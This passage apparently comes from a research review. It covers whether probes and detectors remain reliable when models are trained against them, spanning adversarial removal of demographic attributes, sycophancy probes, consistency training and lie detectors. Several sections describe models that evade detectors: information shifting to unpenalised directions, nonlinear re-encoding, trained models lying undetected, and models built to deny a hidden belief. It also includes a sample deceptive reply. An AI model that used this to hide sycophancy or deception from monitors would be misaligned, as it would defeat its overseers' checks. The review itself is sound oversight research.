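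The embeddings still contributed something, and rare words seem to be one reason. The researchers repeated the experiment ten times and looked for tweets that almost every attacker classified the same way. Words in those tweets were significantly rarer in the training data than words in tweets that split the attackers evenly. Their explanation is that a rare word used mainly by one group appears in too few training steps for the adversary's gradients to change its embedding much. This is plausible and suggests that adversarial training is weakest against unusual signs of an attribute, which a short test is also likely to miss.

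### Whether the leakage holds for new writers

The gender and age results have a weakness that the overfitting check could not reveal. The tweets came from only 436 people, so a random split will usually put the same person's tweets in both the training and test sets, and an attacker can do well by learning the habits of particular people. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2019), which Elazar co-authored, retested these results. It kept the original code and tasks, but tested the attackers on people whose tweets were not used in training and on text from other sources.

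After adversarial training, attackers recovered gender 53.7% of the time for new authors in the same collection. Their accuracy was 52.6% on tweets from 100 newly collected Twitter users, 50.7% on another Twitter dataset, and at or below 50% on blogs, hotel reviews and other social media. Surprisingly, encoders trained without an adversary leaked almost as little on new sources, with attackers reaching 50.9% for the 100 new users. Results for age were similar, except that attackers scored 55.1% on blogs after adversarial training. Barrett and colleagues also asked 28 people to guess the writers' gender from the tweets that attackers had classified most confidently, and these people's ratings did not differ significantly between tweets by men and tweets by women.

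They conclude that the attackers for gender and age had mostly learned correlations specific to one sample. If so, the encoders may have held little general information about gender, and the leakage might never affect decisions about other people. But the adversary had trained on the same sample and missed correlations that an attacker with the same architecture then found, so the retest doesn't make the adversary's score more trustworthy. The retest also did not cover race, where dialect gives the attacker a more general pattern to learn. These results suggest testing an attacker on people and sources that were absent from its training.

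### Transformers and newer methods

Hauzenberger, Masoudian and colleagues later repeated the test on BERT, a transformer like current language models, in *Modular and On-demand Bias Mitigation with Attribute-Removal Subnetworks* (2022). They trained BERT against five adversaries at once, then reported the accuracy of the best of five newly trained attackers. For gender, attacker accuracy fell from 67.2% to 56.9% on short biographies, and from 70.4% to 52.3% on tweets from the same source that Elazar and Goldberg used. Age had five groups, so chance was 20%, and accuracy fell from 53.6% to 31.4%. Performance on the main tasks hardly changed.

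Dialect was harder to remove. In tweets labelled for hate speech, attackers identified it 93.0% of the time before adversarial training and 84.5% afterwards. Leaving most of BERT unchanged and training a small set of extra weights worked best, reducing the attackers' accuracy to about 66%, though results on this dataset varied a lot between runs. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) found that training could reduce an adversary's accuracy on dialect by 2 to 10 points before hate speech detection deteriorated sharply. *Hurtful Words* (2020) added an adversary while pretraining a clinical version of BERT. The model learned to fool the adversary, but a classifier trained afterwards could still extract sensitive attributes.

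These results make it unlikely that the 2018 finding is specific to small recurrent networks. They also show that the amount of information left behind varies widely, from about 2 points above chance for gender in tweets to more than 30 for dialect.

Other methods use no adversary. *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* penalises an upper bound on the information the representation contains about the attribute. To do this, it compresses the representation while training a decoder to reconstruct the input from the representation and the attribute. Because the decoder receives the attribute separately, leaving it out of the representation does not make reconstruction worse. On census records, a fresh attacker identified gender with 77.6% accuracy, compared with 88.8% for an adversarial method and 67.5% for always guessing the more common gender. The authors also tried to reproduce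 the adversarial method's reported success, and found that the method's own adversary performed badly but a fresh one predicted gender easily.

A similar idea appears in recent work on language models. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, write that existing nonlinear methods leave it uncertain whether an attribute is "removed or merely harder to recover". Their own method takes a representation X from a language model and trains an encoder to produce an erased version Z. A decoder then reconstructs X from Z and the attribute C. The training loss is

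L = (reconstruction error) + λ × HSIC(Z, C),

where HSIC is a measure of statistical dependence that captures nonlinear relationships. With a suitable choice of settings, its true value is zero only when Z and C are independent. They prove that if reconstruction is perfect and Z is independent of C, then Z contains no information about the attribute and as much as possible about everything else.

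Training may not reach the ideal outcome the theorem describes, because it estimates HSIC from a finite sample. The theorem also assumes that the attribute is independent of everything worth keeping. In experiments on biographies, the method preserved more information about professions for a given amount of gender leakage than earlier methods. One of those was Obliviator, from *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026), which targets nonlinear dependence directly and measures how much useful information is lost at each degree of erasure. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reduced attackers to near-random accuracy in some configurations, generally by keeping fewer dimensions of the representation. Nonlinear erasure has clearly improved since 2018, but the evidence that it worked on a particular model is still that attackers failed to recover the attribute.

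### Information that a model holds but does not use

The main objection to all these attacker tests is that a model may encode information without using it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) show how easily this happens in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs whose main verbs were in the past tense. Tense could not help with this task, because it never varied. Yet probes could predict tense from the models' representations with 78% to 83% accuracy, about the same as for models trained on ordinary data. Much of this information came from pretrained word embeddings, and accuracy fell to between 61% and 63% when they started from random ones. In an artificial task about the first letters of two strings, they inserted an irrelevant letter at random into half of the strings, and probes could detect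 it well above chance.

In *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021) trained a sentiment classifier on a skewed set of tweets, in which most of the African-American English examples were happy and most of the Standard American English ones were sad. They measured both what the classifier encoded about race and how it treated the two dialect groups. Their method uses several adversaries and penalises them for having similar internal representations, so that each has to detect race in a different way. The table compares this method with others on balanced test data. The gap is the difference in true positive rate between the two dialect groups for one of the two sentiments.

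| Method | Attacker accuracy, hidden layer | Attacker accuracy, output | Gap between groups | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 85.6% | 70.1% | 31.8 points | 71.6% |
| INLP | 66.6% | 66.2% | 25.1 points | 68.5% |
| One adversary | 84.3% | 61.5% | 13.0 points | 74.3% |
| Diverse adversaries | 84.5% | 61.1% | 8.4 points | 74.5% |

The adversarially trained classifiers treated the groups far more equally. They still encoded dialect but relied on it less. Some reliance remained, since the corresponding gap for the other sentiment was still 24.7 points with diverse adversaries, down from 48.4. Looking only at the hidden layer would have suggested that adversarial training had failed and that INLP, which repeatedly deletes linear directions, had done much better.

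Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, agree that recovering information from a representation is poor evidence that the model uses it, and criticise Elazar and Goldberg for treating such recovery as a failure. But they are more pessimistic about removal. They argue that a probe trained to detect one property will often rely partly on another, even when it could detect the first property without it.

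A small example shows how a probe for an attribute can come to use task information as well. Suppose a representation has two numbers, *t* for the task and *a* for the attribute. One group has members at (*t*, *a*) = (1, 1) and (−1, 3), and the other at (−1, −1) and (1, −3). The sign of *a* identifies the group perfectly. A probe that uses only *a* has its boundary at *a* = 0, and the nearest points are at a distance of 1. A probe that uses (*t* + *a*)/√2 also classifies every point correctly, and its nearest points are √2, or about 1.41, from the boundary. Training with common losses tends to produce the wider margin, and therefore tends towards the second probe, which also uses *t*.

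Deleting the direction that this probe uses changes t into (t − a)/2. A task classifier that reads only t, and so used to ignore the attribute, now depends on it. At the point (1, 1), the new value is 0, so the task information is lost there too. Kumar and colleagues prove that similar failures occur under general conditions. They also show that in adversarial training, the adversary can be no more accurate with an encoder that keeps the attribute than with a clean one, while the task classifier gets a wider margin. Training can therefore produce the encoder that keeps the attribute.

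They tested this on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, by measuring how much worse each classifier did than a clean one on examples that broke the usual association between task and attribute. In a task about contradictions, adversarial training reduced but did not eliminate reliance on negation words. On tweets, it did not significantly change reliance on race or gender. In one test, adversarial training caused a classifier that had not been using negation words to start using them.

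This conflicts with the large improvement that Han and colleagues found for race. The experiments differ in several ways, including the encoder and the measure of reliance, but how they set the adversary's weight may matter more. Han and colleagues chose the weight by looking at task accuracy and the gap between groups on balanced data, whereas Kumar and colleagues chose the weight that removed the attribute most effectively. Adversarial training might work better when researchers tune it against a direct measure of the behaviour they want to change, though neither paper tests this.

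Even if the objection is right and no decision ever depended on the leaked information, the adversary in the 2018 experiments still failed to detect information that was there. Unused information can also matter later, because someone else may extract it or further training may teach the model to use it.

### Amnesic probing

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) applied its delete-and-compare test to BERT, a model trained to predict words. The test used INLP to delete a grammatical property from BERT's final representations, then passed the edited representations to BERT's unchanged word-prediction layer.

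Accuracy could drop for reasons other than the loss of the property, so they added two controls. In one, they deleted the same number of random directions to see how much any deletion of that size would lower accuracy. In the other, they gave the deleted property back as an explicit label and retrained the prediction layer. If accuracy recovers, losing the property is enough to explain the drop, and if it doesn't, the deletion probably removed other information too.

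The table gives results for sentences that included the word BERT had to predict. BERT's accuracy before any deletion was about 94%.

| Deleted property | Probe accuracy before deletion | Word prediction after deletion | Word prediction after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
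| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

BERT's final layer evidently relied on parts of speech. Probes could also identify phrase boundaries far more accurately than guessing, which would be right about 59% of the time, but deleting this information did no harm. Across the six properties studied, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of deletion. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers might already have used the phrase boundaries, so the result applies only to the layer they edited.

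Deletion was less informative for grammatical relations between words because INLP had to remove 738 directions, and removing that many at random also destroyed most of BERT's ability to predict words, cutting accuracy to 12.3%. INLP also removes only linear information. When the researchers removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers recovered most of the lost accuracy, coming within 6 to 13 points of their usual level. The later layers had apparently rebuilt the part-of-speech information from what INLP left behind or from correlated features.

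Kumar and colleagues found a more serious problem. INLP lowered accuracy even in classifiers that did not use the property at all, often to the level of guessing, because it removed task information along with the property. Anyone relying on that drop would wrongly conclude that the classifiers had used the property. Comparing the result with random deletion would probably not reveal the mistake, since random directions rarely carry much task information. Restoring the property to see whether accuracy recovers is a better check, but it involves retraining, which makes a recovery harder to interpret. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) uses more targeted deletion methods, which should remove less unrelated information but cannot separate properties that always occur together.

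### From protected attributes to sycophancy

The closest counterpart to sycophancy in these experiments is the gap between dialect groups, because both reflect how much something irrelevant changes an answer. A sentiment classifier should label the same feeling the same way in either dialect, much as an assistant should judge a poem the same way whether or not the user likes it. Han and colleagues' results therefore offer some hope that training against a detector can change behaviour, even when the model still represents what the detector was trained to detect.

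If a sycophancy probe's score falls to the level of guessing after the model trains against it, the probe is in the same position as the adversary at 49%. The natural next step is to train a fresh probe on the model's new answers and test it on users and subjects it wasn't trained on. If researchers can find plenty of sycophantic answers for this training, they already know that the behaviour has survived. They could then use the fresh probe to check whether the activations still distinguish those answers from sound ones, and so whether the original probe missed something it could have learned.

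Researchers could adapt amnesic probing to the poem test by deleting the direction that represents the user's liking or disliking, then checking whether the model's three comments on each poem become more alike. They would need to delete random directions for comparison, and to check that the model could still distinguish good poems from bad ones. A probe trained on ordinary conversations might mix the user's opinion with the poem's quality, since people tend to like better poems. Pairing every poem with both opinions would remove that correlation from the probe's training data, but the example with t and a shows that the probe could still mix the two.

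We can't predict from these studies how often a language model would give up sycophancy and how often it would hide it. The classifiers in these studies choose among a few labels and are trained on correct answers, which discourages them from relying on race where it would lead to errors. Training that rewards an assistant for agreement may not discourage sycophancy in the same way. The assistant can also get past a detector by changing its wording, which a classifier with two possible outputs can't do.

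## Experiments on penalising sycophancy with a probe

Papadatos and Freedman ran the first direct test of a sycophancy probe as a penalty. They applied the probe to the reward model, not the assistant. A reward model may score flattery highly while still representing internally that it is flattery. If so, a probe can detect that representation, and its output can be used to correct the reward.

### Building the probe and setting the penalty

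The probe has a single layer of weights. The researchers trained and tested it on 398 labelled responses of four kinds. The first 100 answered survey questions about language research, and agreeing with the user always counted as sycophantic. Those examples alone would have taught the probe to penalise all agreement, so the researchers added 100 in which the assistant replies to a user who says whether a film review is positive or negative. These counted as sycophantic only if the user and the assistant were both wrong. Another 106 answered open questions, such as whether to agree that 2 + 2 = 5 if it makes someone happy, and the last 92 were comments on poems. The chosen probe classified 94% of the held-out responses correctly. It also gave sycophantic answers higher scores on average in a political quiz that was not in its training data.

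*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a similar precaution with its sycophancy probe. In 29% of its non-sycophantic examples, the assistant agrees with a user who is right.

To choose λ in the penalised reward R − λS, Papadatos and Freedman generated 32 comments on each poem in a calibration set and measured how much the original reward R and the probe's score S varied across these comments. They then set λ so that the standard deviation of λS was on average 0.75 times that of R. For example, if R had a standard deviation of 2 and S had one of 3, λ would be 0.5. The original reward therefore had more influence than the probe over which comment scored highest.

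The researchers used best-of-N sampling with R − λS as the score, drawing up to 32 comments for each prompt from the language model OpenChat-3.5. They did not train the assistant on this reward.

### The positivity gap

They summed up the three-way poem test in one number, the positivity gap. This is the percentage of poems for which "I really like the poem" produces a more positive comment than the neutral request, minus the corresponding percentage for "I really dislike the poem".

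Suppose, using invented numbers, that liking the poem makes the comment more positive for 80 poems out of 100, and disliking it does so for 15. The gap is 80 − 15 = 65 points. If a penalty changes these figures to 55 and 45, the gap falls to 10 points, and the user's opinion has little effect. Figures of 30 and 20 would also give a gap of 10, but that model becomes more critical when a user expresses any opinion, so the two percentages are worth reporting separately. Papadatos and Freedman measured actual figures of 70% and 7% for Starling-LM, an assistant trained with reinforcement learning, a gap of 63 points.

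The main experiment used 300 poems and the reward model UltraRM. As N increased, the gap grew when the procedure selected comments by the original reward and shrank when it selected them by R − λS. In a smaller experiment with 100 poems and another reward model, Starling-RM, the gap shrank under both rewards, but more under the penalised one. To explain why Starling-RM's original reward did not increase sycophancy, Papadatos and Freedman suggest that the model may have been too small to learn to favour it, or that its training data, which came entirely from AI-generated preferences, may not have encouraged it.

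GPT-4 judged the comments without access to the probe, so the smaller gap is good evidence that the selected comments were less sycophantic and didn't just have lower probe scores. Its judgments were noisy. In a check on 20 poems, it changed its verdict 17.5% of the time when the two comments swapped places, so the researchers ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the answers.

The probe might have narrowed the gap by favouring bland comments. In its training examples about poems, the sycophantic comment was positive or negative to match the user, and the non-sycophantic one was neutral. A probe could separate these by detecting any strong opinion. Selecting for low scores would then make comments on every poem more neutral, and the user's opinion would matter less because the assistant would say less about the poem's quality. Papadatos and Freedman left the trade-off between control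 and performance for later work, so we can't tell from their results how much of the improvement came from this.

### What best-of-N sampling leaves untested

Best-of-N sampling doesn't change the assistant's weights, so the assistant could not have learned to hide its sycophancy. Selection can still favour flattery that the probe misses, but choosing from 32 responses can make any kind of response at most 32 times as common. If one comment in 10,000 contains flattery that the probe misses, at most about one in 310 selected comments will contain it. Reinforcement learning applies the same preference over many updates, so it could make such flattery the norm.

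Papadatos and Freedman also did not train a new probe on the selected comments. A new probe might have detected flattery that the original scored too low, though it could not have shown a change in either network's internal encoding, because neither network had changed.

Putting the probe in the reward model would probably help if someone did train the assistant. The assistant can influence a separate reward model only through what it writes, so it could not evade the probe just by shifting its own activations. It would have to use wording that conceals its sycophancy.

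Shapira and colleagues give a theoretical argument for the same kind of penalty. Among all models no more sycophantic than the original, they choose the one closest to what ordinary RLHF would produce, measured by KL divergence. They show that developers can reach this model by subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward. They assume that agreement can be detected reliably during training, and suggest a linear probe as one way to do it. If the probe becomes less reliable as the model changes, the guarantee no longer holds.

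### Training the weights against a sycophancy direction

No published experiment appears to have trained an assistant's weights to lower a sycophancy probe's score and then tested the assistant with a new probe. OpenAI has used a sycophancy score as a reward, and Cundy and Gleave trained models against a lie detector, but neither ran quite this test. In the closest experiment, *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), Fel, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, penalised a model for relying on a sycophancy direction, whether or not its activations contained one.

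They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Let z be the activations at some layer, v the direction that represents the unwanted concept, and s(z) the margin by which the model favours one response over the other. The simplest version of their penalty is

λ E[(∇s(z) · v)²],

where ∇s(z) · v measures how much the margin changes when the activations move slightly along v. Suppose that s = 0.6 × agreement + 0.8 × accuracy. The penalty on agreement is then 0.36λ, and the model can reduce it to zero by changing the 0.6 to 0. It doesn't have to stop representing agreement, and shifting all its activations away from v would not lower the penalty. This suits sycophancy better than penalising a probe's score, since the assistant still has to register the user's opinion.

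The researchers applied this method to sycophancy that models learned from overall patterns in preference data and that filtering individual examples would not remove. In models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the penalty reduced sycophancy without changing the data and preserved general capabilities. A linear probe refitted after training could still detect the concept, which is encouraging. But the need for refitting suggests that the original probe had become less reliable, so a developer who kept using it could have misjudged the trained model.

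Experiments on image classifiers in the same paper show how a probe can stop working. The classifiers had to tell waterbirds from landbirds, but every waterbird in the training images appeared over water and every landbird over land. A network trained normally scored 51.6% on its worst combination of bird and background. Penalising reliance on the background raised this to between 93% and 97.7% in the final layer. When the penalised direction stayed fixed, the network moved the background information to a different direction, where the penalty had no effect. Recomputing the direction every 100 training steps let the penalty follow the information.

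Linear erasure failed differently. When Fel and colleagues applied LEACE to a middle layer during training, a refitted linear probe detected the background only slightly better than chance, scoring 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98, and linear probes worked again within two layers. The network had encoded the information nonlinearly, which the *LEACE* paper had left open as a possibility for networks trained under linear erasure.

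For this reason, Fel and colleagues recommend checking a trained model in five stages. They start with the original probe, then refit a linear one, try a nonlinear one, look in other layers, and finally use a separate model to read the inputs or outputs. In their summary of the sycophancy experiment, they report success at the second stage. A model that passes one test could still fail another, so they measure behaviour separately.

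Training can also use a direction without penalising it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a method that adds the vector for an unwanted trait to the activations during fine-tuning. Because the vector already supplies the trait, the weights need to change less in that direction to fit the data. This procedure does not reward the model for lowering a probe's score.

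### One direction or several

A probe penalty can only discourage the kinds of sycophancy that the probe detects. To find out how many kinds a model distinguishes, Vennemeyer and colleagues compared three behaviours: agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a true one, and praising the user. They used questions that the models could answer correctly when nobody offered an opinion. They calculated a direction for each behaviour by subtracting the average activations without it from the average with it.

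In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for true and false agreement were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07. The direction for praise stayed nearly perpendicular to both throughout. A probe in an early layer would therefore have trouble penalising false agreement without also penalising true agreement, while a probe in a later layer could separate them.

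Vennemeyer and colleagues then added these directions to the activations to see whether each would change only its own behaviour. In Qwen3-30B, adding the direction for false agreement changed its rate by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers, and changed the more affected of the other two behaviours by only 1.0 point. The separation was less clean in LLaMA-3.1-8B, where the direction for praise changed the rate of praise by 38.8 points and that of another behaviour by 7.9. These experiments mostly used simple sums and facts, with praise that the researchers wrote into the responses. The researchers also tested false agreement on harder questions and longer conversations, but had no natural benchmark for praise.

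False agreement may itself have several forms. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, separated factual sycophancy, where the assistant accepts a false claim after correcting it, from opinion sycophancy, where it drops a neutral position and adopts the user's view. They trained a probe on each form and tested each probe on both. The table gives the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen sycophantic response above a randomly chosen non-sycophantic one, so guessing would give 0.5.

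| Training data → test data | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual → factual | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Factual → opinion | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinion → factual | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Opinion → opinion | 0.93 | 0.92 |

In Gemma, a probe trained on either factual or opinion sycophancy also works well on the other. In Llama, a probe trained on factual examples is only a little better than guessing on opinions, so a penalty based on it could leave opinion sycophancy mostly untouched. A single probe trained on both forms detected both in Llama, with a score of 0.92 on each. However, using two separate directions worked better for changing the behaviour. The lowest rate of opinion sycophancy that Baez and colleagues could reach in Llama without too many unclear responses was 14% with a single combined direction and 7% when they adjusted the two directions separately.

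Different forms of sycophancy may also arise at different stages of training. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) examined 13 versions of open models, from base models trained only to predict text to finished assistants. Every base model deferred to claims in the prompt. Dropping a correct answer when the user objected was largely absent from base models but appeared in every version with further training. Penalising sycophancy during reinforcement learning might prevent models from learning to drop correct answers, but it would have to undo their existing deference to claims in the prompt.

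Sycophancy can also change without much movement along the direction a probe reads. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steered models with vectors for general roles such as a sceptic or a judge. These vectors had low similarity to the usual sycophancy direction, yet selected ones reduced measured sycophancy 68% as much as that direction did in Gemma and 98% as much in Qwen. The paper cautions that a different direction doesn't prove a different mechanism. But if sycophancy can fall this way, it could perhaps also rise, and a probe for the usual direction might miss it.

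### Training answers to stay the same

Other methods train directly on the behaviour by teaching the model to give the same answer when the user's opinion changes. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, turned examples from 17 public datasets into true and false claims, such as that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. In each training prompt, a professor agrees or disagrees with the claim at random, and the correct answer depends only on the claim. Wei and colleagues removed claims that the model got wrong when nobody gave an opinion, because a model that doesn't know the truth would learn to agree or disagree at random.

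Researchers trained four versions of Google's Flan-PaLM, with 8 to 540 billion parameters. On survey questions with no correct answer, the trained models repeated the user's view 4.7% to 10.0% less often. The models were also tested on obviously false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446, that a mathematics professor claimed to believe. Before training, they tended to agree with the professor. Afterwards, the three larger models almost always disagreed, but the smallest began agreeing with every false sum.

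Accounts differ on how far this training generalises. Papadatos and Freedman write that the improvement on the survey about language research did not carry over to the surveys on philosophy and politics. Wei and colleagues describe the reductions on those two as smaller but "nonnegligible". Both accounts are consistent with the method working best on prompts like its training data, since the language survey used a similar template. Another weakness is that all the sums were false, so a model that disagreed with everything would get a perfect score. The researchers tried adding true sums, but the models couldn't reliably recognise them as true even without a user's opinion.

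Consistency training uses the model's own answers as the target. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, paired ordinary multiple-choice questions with versions in which the user prefers a wrong answer. They compared two ways of making the model treat both versions alike:

- **Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT)** records the model's response to the ordinary question and trains it to give that response to the version with the opinion.
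- **Activation consistency training (ACT)** trains the activations on the version with the opinion to match the original model's activations on the ordinary question. Its loss is the average of ‖h_opinion − h_ordinary‖² over all layers and over the words that end both prompts.

The table shows how often each model avoided the user's wrong suggestion on MMLU, a large exam-style benchmark that was not in the training data. Models in the DPO column were trained on the same pairs, with the response to the ordinary question as the preferred one.

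| Model | Before training | BCT | ACT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 72.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 73.0% |

BCT improved every model, with little or no loss of accuracy on ordinary questions. When the researchers trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on old responses from GPT-3.5 instead of fresh ones, its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 90.3% to 66.4%, and the model became more sycophantic.

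BCT largely avoids the detector problem because it has no learned score for the model to fool. Its loss is low only when the model gives nearly the same response whether or not the prompt includes the user's opinion. In Gemma 3 4B, the activations for the two versions of a question moved further apart during BCT, even though the answers became more consistent. Someone who looked only at the activations might have concluded that the training had failed.

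ACT compares activations only on the final part of the prompt, so the model can still attend to the user's opinion while generating its response. Irpan and colleagues saw signs of this in a preliminary test on Gemma 2 2B. When they overwrote the prompt's activations with those from the ordinary question, the model avoided the wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. They attribute the remaining cases to factual errors or to the model attending to the opinion as it responded.

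Neither method guarantees anything about kinds of pressure that were absent from training. Both the training and test questions were multiple choice, so the results are weak evidence of how a model would comment on a poem. There is some evidence that resistance to pressure can generalise. Mohsin and Fox (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, used reinforcement learning with five rewards, including ones for factual correctness, holding a position under pressure and using the evidence in the prompt. On a separate benchmark, this reduced sycophancy by up to 17 points when the user suggested an answer, although training had not included that kind of pressure. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) describes training without labels for which answers are correct or sycophantic.

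Consistency training can also go too far, because a user's statement is sometimes valid evidence. *BASIL* (2025) raises the same problem for tests of sycophancy. Wei and colleagues' synthetic prompts teach a model to ignore a linguistics professor on questions presented as linguistics. That is harmless when the model already knows the answer, as their filtering ensures, but it could be a bad habit when the model doesn't. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their models might learn to ignore too much. Consistency training also preserves any mistakes in the model's original answers.

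### Causal reward models

Causal reward models apply the idea of invariance to the reward instead of the assistant. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) want the reward to stay the same when an irrelevant attribute Z changes, such as response length or agreement with the user. Since it is hard to produce two responses that differ only in Z, they only require rewards to have the same distribution for responses with and without Z. They add a penalty called maximum mean discrepancy, which is the largest difference between the two groups in the average of any function from a chosen class. This avoids one weakness of adversarial training, because there is no separate adversary that can fall behind.

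Equal distributions don't guarantee that Z has no effect on the reward. A reward model could reward agreement on easy questions and penalise it by the same amount on hard ones, and the two distributions might still match. Wang and colleagues therefore describe their condition as necessary but not sufficient.

To test the method on sycophancy, they added "Yes, you are right." to the start of the preferred response in 80% of training pairs and the rejected response in the other 20%. They trained reward models on these pairs, used them to train Llama-3 8B with reinforcement learning, and sampled 50 responses to each test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 responses contained the phrase for 92.67% of prompts. The penalty reduced this to 62.64%, and to 19.78% when they applied it separately to preferred and rejected responses. The separate version probably did better because the phrase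 was much more common in preferred responses, so forcing the overall distributions to match would also have made it harder for the reward model to prefer good responses.

These reductions are large, but we can learn little about sycophancy from the experiment. The user's suggested answer was always correct, so agreeing was right, and the method mainly taught the model to drop an unnecessary phrase. The label in Wang and colleagues' test was a fixed string of words, so a model that opened with "Quite right" instead would have counted as free of sycophancy. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), which separates relevant from irrelevant information inside the reward model, also includes a test with a planted opening phrase. A causal reward model for real sycophancy would need labels showing which responses give in to the user, and a detector would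 probably have to supply them.

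## Experiments on training models with a lie detector

Researchers have tested labels from a learned detector more thoroughly for lying than for sycophancy. The two overlap, because if an assistant answers correctly when nobody offers an opinion but falsely when the user prefers the false answer, it usually has the information to answer correctly. Lying is easier to measure, because researchers can put the relevant facts in the prompt and check the answer against them.

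Cundy and Gleave used a lie detector to help label preference data, then trained language models on the labels. Depending on the setup, the trained model lied in as few as 8% or as many as 93% of its answers. In the 93% case, almost all of the lies went undetected.

### How accurate lie detectors are before training

Much of the optimism about lie detectors comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). Its probes were trained on the activations of models given contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive. According to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), they reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 on kinds of deception absent from their training data. AUROC, which Baez and colleagues also used for sycophancy probes, is a ranking measure on which guessing gives 0.5.

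In practice a detector also needs a threshold, and the results are weaker once one is set. The original paper reported a true positive rate (TPR) of at least 96% with false alarms on 1% of honest answers. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found that the code for setting the threshold did not match the method. The code used the scores of single tokens (words or parts of words) pooled across all responses, instead of each response's average score. After they corrected this, the TPR fell to 73.2%. In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, a drop of that size could mean that training produced a deceptive model instead of an honest one.

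Cooney and colleagues also tested detectors on models trained to lie. Such models are hard to make because they must believe that what they say is false. A model trained to call the sky green, for example, is lying only if it still believes otherwise. They therefore built 13 models whose written reasoning revealed the hidden belief. One learned to assume that the user is a woman and to deny making that assumption. When the user asks for a French translation of "I was very pleased with the trip", the model uses feminine endings, but when asked directly about the user's gender, it claims to have no information.

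The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it doesn't flag. For a probe built with Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method, the median fell from 0.85 on models prompted to lie to 0.52 on models trained to lie, which is close to guessing. Its AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so some of the probe's failure came from a badly placed threshold. A probe that reads the activations while the model answers "did you lie in the last message?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65 in balanced accuracy. A language model that read the written reasoning did best on the trained models, at 0.82, but the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed their lies.

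A probe can give reversed results on data unlike its training data. EleutherAI, a research group, tested five linear probes, and each had significantly reversed results on at least one such dataset. *The Truth Was Never Gone* found an almost complete reversal. Truth probes fitted only where the model was following honest instructions had an AUROC near zero at the final layer when the model was deceptive. Probes fitted on both honest and deceptive contexts scored 1.000, even on a model that had learned through rewards to answer falsely in every test. The information was therefore still in the model, but the first probes had learned the wrong rule for reading it. The experiment used artificial answer codes, so results may be less clear in real conversations.

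*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes and found that the design of the system prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance, far more than the choice of layer or training data. Choosing the best single probe raised AUROC by 0.032 over the baseline, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception, with hindsight, raised it by 0.108. A true positive rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which types of deception it was measured on.

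### Putting the detector into preference learning

Some reviewers can recognise lies but are expensive, while cheaper ones may prefer a plausible lie to an unwelcome truth. Cundy and Gleave therefore study a procedure called Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors (SOLiD), in which a lie detector reads every response and sends only suspicious ones to the expensive reviewers.

The researchers built DolusChat, a dataset of 65,000 conversations. In each one, a prompt gives the assistant several facts, at least one of them sensitive, and is paired with a truthful and a deceptive response. In one example, the assistant is an entertainment app that has recommended unsuitable content to children because of a faulty filter. The company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened recently. The truthful response describes the incident, and the deceptive one says the system has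 been working normally.

The detector is a logistic regression on activations from the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, read at the end of the response. Cundy and Gleave trained it on 5% of the conversations, and it reached an AUROC of 0.993 on other conversations from the same dataset. They then varied its threshold. The detector caught about 70% of lies when it flagged 0.1% of truthful responses, and about 90% when it flagged 1%. To catch more than 99% of lies, it had to flag over 10% of truthful responses.

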